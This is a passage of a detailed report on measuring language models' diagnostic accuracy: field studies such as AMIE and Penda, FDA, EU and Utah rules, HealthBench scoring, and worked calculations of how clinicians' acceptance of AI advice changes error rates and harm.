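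The health workers liked the advice and often acted on it, changing the diagnosis in 41% of the notes and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine and anaemia tests that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

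A health worker's notes can mislead both a reviewer and the model, because a plan may fit the notes perfectly even when the health worker never asked about the symptom that mattered. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Poor history-taking therefore explains only a small part of the disappointing result.

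The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. On tests and prescriptions, the model's suggestions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed roughly a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer to the physician's.

This is a reason to doubt that 16% fewer diagnostic errors in Penda's notes meant 16% fewer wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't disprove it. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and were seeing patients beyond their normal work. They would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Eight physicians set the standard for the ratings, and they could be wrong too. The laboratory tests don't depend on the physicians' judgment, but they cover only three conditions.

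### An AI that takes the history in Boston

A model can question patients directly instead of depending on a clinician's notes. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before their visits. AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

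The researchers chose the patients cautiously. Each was an existing patient of the practice who did not need emergency care, had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language, and had a computer rather than only a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in those months.

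The physician supervising each conversation had instructions to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of being hurt, the AI caused serious distress, clinical harm seemed possible, or the patient asked to stop. No conversation had to be stopped. The supervisor added something three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

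None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging for a first trial in a clinic, but a problem that arises once in every 100 conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing. The study is least informative about emergencies, because none of the participants went on to emergency care. If the 74-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis had mentioned when she booked that her sight had greyed, staff would probably have sent her straight to emergency care. If she had mentioned only a headache, she might have qualified for the study, and her safety could have depended on AMIE's questions. The study can't show how AMIE would have handled her.

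To find out how accurate AMIE's lists were, three physicians read the patients' records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. Ninety-eight patients had kept their appointments:

| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

The 90% comes from a fairly forgiving test, because AMIE had seven attempts and a very close diagnosis also counted. On the other hand, AMIE could not examine patients or read their records.

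The reference diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced them, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. The effect was probably not large, since accuracy was only somewhat lower for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

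Physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of having examined the patient, and they could also read AMIE's transcript. However, clinicians write notes to treat a patient, not to list every possibility they considered, which favoured AMIE in the comparison.

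The AMIE study had no control group, so it could not show whether talking to AMIE improved patients' health. Clinicians who had read the transcript called it helpful in 75% of their survey responses, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Google funded the study and employs many of the researchers. Brodeur and colleagues also describe another form of supervision, at Alan Health, whose chatbot answers patients directly and a physician rates each reply within 15 minutes.

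Microsoft's planned study at the same medical centre does not seem to have produced any published results by early December 2026.

### Agreement with a clinician over telemedicine

Saenz and colleagues moved closer to autonomous use in a 2026 study of an AI system for telemedicine. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the clinicians did not see the AI's diagnosis, so the study avoids the circularity in the AMIE study. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases above a confidence threshold and 87.0% of those below it.

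The 96.3% agreement rate comes from 1,094 encounters above the threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues do not report how many encounters fell below it, so the overall rate is uncertain. If a quarter of all encounters did, overall agreement would be about 94%, and if half did, about 92%. The study also included only encounters with a single problem and a fairly definite diagnosis, which leaves out many of the patients for whom a wrong answer is most likely.

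The threshold seems useful because it held back 82.1% of the AI diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one. But in the AMIE study, the model's confidence had no clear relationship with its accuracy. The two studies used different systems and patients, so a clinic that wanted to send uncertain cases to a doctor would need to test whether its own system's confidence tracks accuracy in its own patients.

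Agreement is also different from accuracy, because the clinician may be wrong. Suppose the clinicians were right in 90% of encounters and the AI agreed with them in 96.3%. The AI's accuracy could then be anywhere from 86.3%, if the clinician was right every time the two disagreed, to 93.7%, if the AI was.

The errors that matter most may be those that the clinician and the AI both make. A clinician on a video call cannot feel the artery at a patient's temple. If both decided that the 74-year-old woman had a tension headache, their agreement would count as a success in the study, and she could still go blind. Researchers would discover such a mistake only by following patients for weeks, as Brodeur and colleagues did, or by testing them independently, as Abaluck and colleagues did.

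### What hospitals can learn from everyday use

A hospital's records of using a model could in principle reveal harms too rare for any of these studies to detect, but they are less useful if clinicians stop using the model. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in an emergency department, reports that staff integrated the system safely but used it less over the four weeks. At Penda, however, use of the first version rose over three months.

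Even heavy use may yield little information about errors. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a model built into the patient records of an academic medical centre. Staff used it 74,729 times between September 2025 and April 2026 but rated only 1,196 of those interactions (1.6%) with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 39% of the rated answers the researchers analysed from the last 19 weeks got a thumbs down.

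The model's error rate could be much higher or lower than 39%. Staff may reject a correct answer because it is too long, or accept a wrong one because it sounds right. Nurses rated answers relatively often, while junior doctors used the system a lot but seldom rated it, so the ratings don't represent typical users. Unell and colleagues could predict rejections moderately well from the question, the department and the user's job, which might help a hospital decide which answers to check. Someone would still have to compare those answers with what happened to the patients to find out whether they were right.

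## What regulators and developers require before use

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom set no minimum accuracy that a language model must reach before doctors or patients can use it for diagnosis. The evidence they require depends on the product's intended use, meaning what its maker offers it for, who reads the output and what happens next. The maker may have to run a clinical study or describe its past tests in writing, or it may not have to provide any evidence.

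### When a diagnostic tool counts as a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose disease can be one. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains how the agency applies that exclusion. A product stays outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

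1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

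A model that reads a doctor's notes and returns a differential diagnosis can meet all four criteria for software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. If it does, its maker needs no FDA review and does not have to show the agency an accuracy figure. A model that reads medical scans directly fails the first criterion and is a device.

The FDA (2026) recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing the data behind the software and the results of its validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom it is untested. The agency does not say how good those results must be. It also assumes that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will check it properly. The dermatology experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because citations made physicians more willing to accept wrong answers.

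Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Tools that predict a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours are therefore regulated as devices, as are alarms for stroke or sepsis. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can fall outside device regulation.

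Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". It is unclear whether the term covers the case of the 74-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis. Her headache had lasted three weeks and looked routine, but her doctor had to start steroids the same afternoon, and nobody could know it was urgent before considering the right disease.

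Software that gives a single diagnosis fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example of a tool that usually lists several diagnoses but names just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A clinician must still review and finalise the result.

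According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. This is a particular problem for diagnosis, because an overconfident model might name only tension headache for the 74-year-old woman because it had wrongly ruled out the alternatives. The maker could check for this by testing how often the model leaves out the reference diagnosis, but the FDA does not ask for that test.

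Software that advises patients directly is a device under the guidance, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. General chatbots currently fall outside the agency's oversight, MedTech Dive reports, even though people ask them the same questions.

On 7 January 2026, a day after publishing the new guidance, the FDA also withdrew a document containing older advice on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The version of the new guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January still refers makers to the withdrawn document.

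### What the FDA may ask of generative models

FDA authorisation does not guarantee that anyone has measured a product's effect on patients. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The remaining devices may still have been tested, because the FDA can accept other evidence, including tests on past records.

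Generative models have even less of a track record with the agency. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's (2026) announcement in June that the FDA had cleared its AI product, which follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) suggests an explanation. The product converses with patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises, so the FDA may not count it as a generative device. In any case, the clearance gives a hospital little evidence of how well a language model diagnoses.

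The FDA's outside advisers first discussed language models for clinical use in November 2024. They considered testing before sale, risk management and monitoring afterwards, but disagreed about who should be responsible. Some thought it might be manufacturers or hospitals, and a few questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo warned that these systems give users the impression of real intelligence because they present information in a humanlike way. He thought local oversight probably mattered more than national rules. At a second meeting, in November 2025, experts raised concerns about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for mental health support.

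In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper for comment that sets no requirements. The agency proposes to rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Among the paper's examples, according to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

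Manufacturers would then test the finished product, not just the underlying model, in a way loosely based on how doctors qualify. The FDA lists ten abilities to examine. Several correspond to weaknesses that researchers have found in language models:

- recognising emergencies, where both missed emergencies and needless referrals count as failures
- admitting uncertainty, where false confidence counts as a safety failure
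- gathering information, including asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early
- giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question

For a diagnostic tool, these would be more informative than a top-1 score on written cases. The FDA also recognises that public tests may be too easy, may not represent real patients, or may have leaked into a model's training data. It would allow a model to grade the answers if the grader were independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

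Some products would also need evidence from clinical settings. The options range from running the software on past patients' data to a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. The intermediate options are tests with actors, reviews by clinicians, and "shadow deployment", in which the software runs during real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The studies of telemedicine and of health workers in Nigeria used similar safeguards. The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study.

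The FDA has not proposed a pass mark. It suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The choice could decide whether a product passes. On Microsoft's journal cases, a device could miss nearly two thirds of the diagnoses and still match the average generalist using reference works. A specialist panel would probably set a much higher standard. The FDA asks which kind of doctor to use for the comparison, and notes that the right test for decision support may be how well the clinician and the device do together.

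Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's discussion paper covers how to test devices but not how a manufacturer should decide what result is acceptable. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. These gaps are large, though perhaps forgivable in a document meant to start a discussion. Covington thinks formal policy could take several more months or years.

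The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies, strongly supports this because it would lower the cost of reaching the market. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade would be safe only if monitoring could find wrong diagnoses. The staff ratings that Unell and colleagues studied were sparse, which suggests that ordinary user feedback may not find them.

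A pilot scheme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating products by independence and consequence but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools.

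### Utah's experiment with autonomous prescriptions

Utah has gone further than the FDA towards allowing autonomous use, but for a narrower task than diagnosis. In January 2026 the state approved a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients must already be stable on their treatment. The pilot excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk medicines and drugs that need regular laboratory checks (Medical Economics, 2026). The software must pass a case to a physician if the patient describes worrying symptoms.

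Supervision loosens in three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision after the fact, according to Healthesystems, and later they check a sample of about 10%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean far more checking.

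Before its Utah prescription refill pilot launched, Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. But in the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the software had worked alone, it would have approved about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests (0.72 × 0.09) that physicians did not support.

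Not all of those renewals would have been harmful, since a physician might just have wanted to see the patient first. But the 91% could be too high. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were approving recommendations the software had already made, so they may have been inclined to agree. Utah has begun an independent review.

The phases limit how many patients an undiscovered problem could affect, but 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. The next 1,000 will receive their drugs before anyone checks.

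Utah's medical board raised concerns about the software authorising prescriptions without clinical oversight. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state's AI office then examined whether to require access to the patient's health records in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Without these records, the software may depend on patients to mention a condition that makes a drug unsafe.

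Doctronic's agreement requires evidence about renewals because renewals are the software's intended use. The table compares the pilot with three hypothetical uses of the same software under US rules.

| Intended use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Renewing a stable patient's prescription (the Utah pilot) | Agreement with physicians, reported to the state each month |
| Giving a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses for a non-urgent problem | None for the FDA, if the doctor can review the basis |
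| Telling a patient whether a headache needs emergency care | Evidence for a medical device, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules |
| Finding a haemorrhage on a brain scan | Evidence for a medical device |

The same underlying model could be used in all four rows, but a 91% agreement rate on renewals would be almost no evidence of how well it performs in the other three. Utah can relax its own rules but not federal device law.

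### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law regulates more diagnostic software because the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no general exemption for tools whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a literal reading, class III could include a tool for diagnosing headaches, since a missed case of giant cell arteritis can cause permanent blindness.

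An independent organisation must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. The maker must provide clinical evidence that the product performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but the law sets no accuracy threshold. Prof. Valmed, for example, carries the European mark for medical devices but did poorly on the hard cases in the ALLIANCE trial. The certification may still have been right, but the mark does not guarantee accuracy on difficult diagnoses.

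The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and makers must state that level in the instructions. Makers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. A hospital would therefore receive an accuracy figure, but the maker could have measured it on an easy test.

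These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The existing device rules still apply.

Great Britain still classifies software under older device rules. These put some diagnostic tools in the lowest class, where makers can declare compliance themselves. In 2023 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general language model is unlikely to count as a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose probably does. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

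### What developers test and what they permit

Developers test medical ability even when no regulator asks them to. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Working with 262 physicians, the company wrote 48,562 criteria for good and bad replies, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader model decides which criteria a reply meets:

score = points earned, including penalties ÷ total points available for good behaviour

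Suppose the 74-year-old woman describes her headache and aching jaw to a chatbot, and its reply is graded on four criteria written by physicians, with weights invented for this example. The reply earns 10 points for urging her to see a doctor the same day, 6 for asking about her sight, and 4 for naming giant cell arteritis. It loses 9 for telling her to wait for a routine appointment. A reply that names the disease and asks about her sight, but tells her to wait, scores (4 + 6 − 9) out of a possible 20, or 5%. A reply that only urges her to see a doctor that day scores 50%, although it never names the disease.

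HealthBench can reward safe advice that a test of diagnosis would count as an error, so its scores can't be converted into a diagnostic error rate. A model that scores 60% has earned an average of 60% of the available points, which could include full marks for clear writing and none for spotting an emergency.

o3 scored 60% when OpenAI released the test. The company also selected 1,000 especially difficult conversations as HealthBench Hard, on which GPT-5 scored 46.2% in August 2025. Newer general models did better still in the 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison, with at least 77% on HealthBench conversations, though some of that rise may come from differences in the sample and the grading.

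OpenAI's model card for its two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, reports results on the HealthBench benchmark but states that the models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review healthcare advice before a business's product gives it to consumers. Both policies specify who must be involved, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for the model.

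The gap between intended and actual use is widest in consumer products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. It also reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. Many of them were presumably seeking a diagnosis.

A disclaimer can help keep a product outside device law, because device status depends on what the maker intends. In its discussion paper, the FDA takes a stricter view of the output itself. Innolitics explains that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a reply less directive if the rest of it told the patient what to do. A chatbot that told the 74-year-old woman her headache could wait would be directing her care, even with a disclaimer. But the FDA would apply this reasoning only to products it regards as devices, and the paper does not settle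 which chatbots those are.

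## From a measured error rate to a decision about use

Regulators set no minimum accuracy for diagnosis, so a hospital has to judge for itself whether a model's test score is good enough. It can do much of this with simple arithmetic. The inputs in the calculations below are hypothetical unless attributed to a study, and a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

### Adjusting a score for ordinary patients

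Suppose a model is right in 51% of cases of rare disease, which is about what leading models score on DiagnosisArena, and in 95% of all other cases. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a rare disease, the model's accuracy there would be:

0.02 × 51% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.1%

A model that fails half of a hard test could be right about 94% of ordinary patients. This assumes that it diagnoses rare diseases as accurately in the clinic as on the test. The true figure could be lower, because the test's journal cases came fully investigated and neatly written up, or higher, because the test's makers removed the cases that models found easy.

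The clinic can't work out from the model's 94% accuracy how many patients would die from its errors. Among 10,000 patients, the model would miss 98 cases of rare diseases and 490 cases of common ones. Suppose one in five of the missed rare-disease cases is fatal, compared with one in 500 of the missed common-disease cases. About 20 patients would die because of a missed rare disease and one because of a missed common disease, so 17% of the errors would cause 95% of the deaths.

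Suppose an update raises accuracy on common diseases to 97% but lowers it on rare ones to 31%. Overall accuracy rises to 95.7%, so a hospital that looked only at the average would install the update, even though deaths would rise from about 21 to 28.

A clinic would do better to group its patients by how much harm a missed diagnosis would cause than by how rare the disease is, because some dangerous diseases are common and many rare ones are mild. To do this, it needs the model's miss rate on must-not-miss diagnoses, which test results often leave out.

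### When a clinician can overrule the model

In decision support, a model's wrong diagnosis harms the patient only if the clinician accepts it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice, distinguishes four outcomes when one side is right and the other wrong. A person who starts out wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or keep their own, and a person who starts out right can switch to the AI's wrong answer or keep their own. Only the switches change the error rate:

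change in error rate = − (clinician wrong × model right × good advice accepted) + (clinician right × model wrong × bad advice accepted)

Here "model right" is the share of cases the model gets right among those the clinician gets wrong, and "model wrong" is the share it gets wrong among those the clinician gets right.

Suppose the clinicians at a clinic misdiagnose 10% of their patients. The model is right about half of those patients, and the clinicians accept its correct advice half the time. The model is wrong about 15% of the patients the clinicians diagnose correctly. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients under two assumptions about how often the clinicians accept bad advice.

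| | Clinicians accept 10% of bad advice | Clinicians accept 59% of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the model | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 25 | 25 |
| New errors | About 14 | About 80 |
| Errors with the model | About 89 (8.9%) | About 155 (15.5%) |

The model does no net good or harm if clinicians accept about 18.5% of its bad advice (25 ÷ 135). The 59% that Sivanathan and colleagues give for the Kenyan clinics may be too high for this calculation, because it includes advice that clinicians followed only in part and cases in which their own plan was already wrong.

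On its own, this model would misdiagnose 185 of the 1,000 patients, nearly twice as many as the clinicians. It can still help clinicians who are selective about when to follow it, but a clinician who always followed it would make the same 185 errors.

Bad advice matters much less when the model is better and the clinicians are less accurate. In the dermatology experiment with the assistant CORA, physicians were initially wrong in 215 of 736 decisions, and CORA's advice led them to correct 110 of those. CORA was wrong in only 48 of the decisions they had got right. Even if they had accepted all 48 wrong answers, they would have finished with fewer errors than they started with.

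How often people accept bad advice varies widely between experiments. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

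The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more worrying experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these drops may be larger than they would be in a hospital.

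In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data to the interface made them follow the AI more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Their decisions improved only because most of the advice was right.

That kind of improvement would not make the model safe in the hypothetical clinic, where a net benefit requires clinicians to accept good advice more than 2.7 times as readily as bad advice (135 ÷ 50). A more persuasive model that raised both acceptance rates in proportion would only enlarge the existing net effect, whether good or bad.

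The benefit also depends on whether the model and the clinician make mistakes about the same patients. They probably often do, because a patient who doesn't mention her aching jaw is hard for both to diagnose. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that researchers often assume human and model errors are independent. The hypothetical clinic example assumed that the model was right about 50% of the patients whom the clinicians misdiagnosed. If the errors were independent, that figure would be 81.5%, and the selective clinicians' error rate would fall to 7.6%. The overlap therefore removes about half the benefit. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this correlation between errors as a limit on what a person and a model can gain by working together.

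### Weighing errors by harm and cost

A clinic can make fewer errors and still do more harm. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) therefore weights each corrected decision by the loss it prevents and subtracts the cost of giving the advice. The same approach works for the clinic:

change in harm = harm from new errors − harm prevented by corrections + harm and cost of needless tests

Among 10,000 patients, the selective clinicians would correct 250 errors and make 135 new ones. Suppose a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, as in NOHARM. If all the corrected errors are mild but 15 of the new ones are severe, the corrections prevent 250 units of harm while the new errors add 480. The clinic would make 115 fewer errors but do more harm. If 10 of the corrected errors were also severe, the harm prevented would equal the harm added.

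Unnecessary tests could still change the result. If the model's warnings led to 500 unnecessary scans and biopsies, and each counted as 0.2 units for its cost, risk and worry, they would add another 100 units.

The right weights for different errors depend on what people value, so nobody can measure them. A doctor who thinks missing giant cell arteritis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should order the biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above about 2% (1 ÷ 51). If the doctor thinks it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9% (1 ÷ 11). Two hospitals could therefore agree on a model's accuracy and still reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

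The extra time a tool takes also matters. At Penda Health, visits took about a quarter longer with the tool. At that pace, a clinician with a full waiting room would see about a fifth fewer patients, and an error rate calculated from completed visits would not include the people who went home without being seen.

A correct diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors are still better than models at deciding what to do next. The evidence is mixed. Models outscored physicians on written management cases, but in the AMIE study, clinicians' plans for real patients were more practical. A hospital can avoid the question by counting wrong decisions directly, whatever the diagnosis was.

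### What a small study without harm can rule out

Severe harms carry the most weight but are also the hardest to count, because a small study may not see any. If each patient has a probability *p* of severe harm, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a study without any harm leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

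(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which approximates it for samples larger than 30.

| Patients in the study, none harmed | Highest rate not ruled out | Harms at that rate among a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
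| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Since supervisors stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations, that study rules out only stoppage rates above about 3%.

The rule covers only harms that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long. AMIE's supervisors were watching for danger and distress during the conversation, and might not have recognised a serious disease that sounded like a cold.

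The limit is also looser for the patients at greatest risk. If 1% of patients have a must-not-miss diagnosis, a study of 3,000 patients would include about 30 of them. Even if the model recognised all 30, its true miss rate for such diagnoses could be almost 10%.

### Arguments for wider use

People who want wider use often begin with the "clinician wrong" term. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. In the August 2026 article she wrote for the magazine Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown points to o1's results against physicians and argues that models could help doctors, and perhaps improve patients' health, "if we let them". Her examples of obstacles are weaker, because the Nevada and Illinois laws she criticises restrict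 AI in mental health care, not in the diagnosis of physical disease.

Half a million is a terrible toll, but it comes from a very large number of visits, so the error rate per visit may be fairly low. If the hypothetical clinicians misdiagnosed 6% of patients instead of 10%, the break-even point would fall from 18.5% to 10.6%. The more accurate the clinicians are, the more selective they have to be for the model to help.

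The argument is stronger where patients have no clinician. Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the AMIE study, describe a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in nearly every country. The title of Walker and Gorenstein (2026), *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, suggests that cost is part of the problem. They interview Bob Wachter, a physician who is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a golden age of medicine. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim access to medical AI as a right, but only where it significantly improves their health.

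A model can do harm even when there is no doctor for it to mislead, because it can still lead people away from a good decision of their own. For example, a chatbot might suggest lying down to someone with a sudden, severe headache who would otherwise have called an ambulance. In the British trial, people who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as people who did not, so any good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. We therefore cannot assume that a chatbot would help just because no doctor is available.

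Models are improving quickly, which should raise "model right" and lower "model wrong". In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Eric Topol acknowledges that the models in published studies are usually out of date by the time the papers appear, so enthusiasts can blame any poor result on an old model. Topol answers that they should test the new one and publish quickly.

Better models may not be enough, either. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the hypothetical one, and is right about 75% of the patients whom clinicians misdiagnose and wrong about only 7.5% of the others. If clinicians still accepted 59% of its bad advice and half of its good advice, their error rate would be 10.2%, slightly higher than with no model. Clinicians might also become less careful as the model improved, since they would see fewer mistakes.

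Many people already use these models. Topol cites surveys in which 12% of American adults used an AI chatbot every day and, in March 2026, 35% of 1,700 doctors used generative AI for direct patient care. This doesn't show that the models help, but it means a hospital that refuses to provide a tested tool can't assume its doctors will use none. They may use an untested one on their phones, and nobody will record what advice they accept.

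Delaying the use of AI can also lead to deaths. Topol's best examples come from AI that reads images, not from language models. He counts 44 randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find growths during colonoscopy, and complains that using it is still not standard practice. He thinks there is very little evidence that language models improve health, and wants trials before doctors rely on them for important decisions.

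Without that evidence, nobody knows whether using the model now or waiting would harm more patients. In a health system with 100,000 patients a year, delaying the hypothetical model by a year would leave about 1,150 avoidable errors in place if clinicians accepted a tenth of its bad advice, but would prevent about 5,500 errors if they accepted 59% of it. This is a good reason to run a trial soon, but not to skip it.

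### Arguments for waiting

The most common objection is that researchers have estimated few of these terms in real patients. In April 2026, the editors of *Nature Medicine* wrote that evidence of value for patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce", according to Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*. They warned that hospitals may adopt medical AI faster than anyone can understand its value. ICT Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises a similar argument that Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg made in the same journal. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* also found that much of the evidence on diagnostic AI concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

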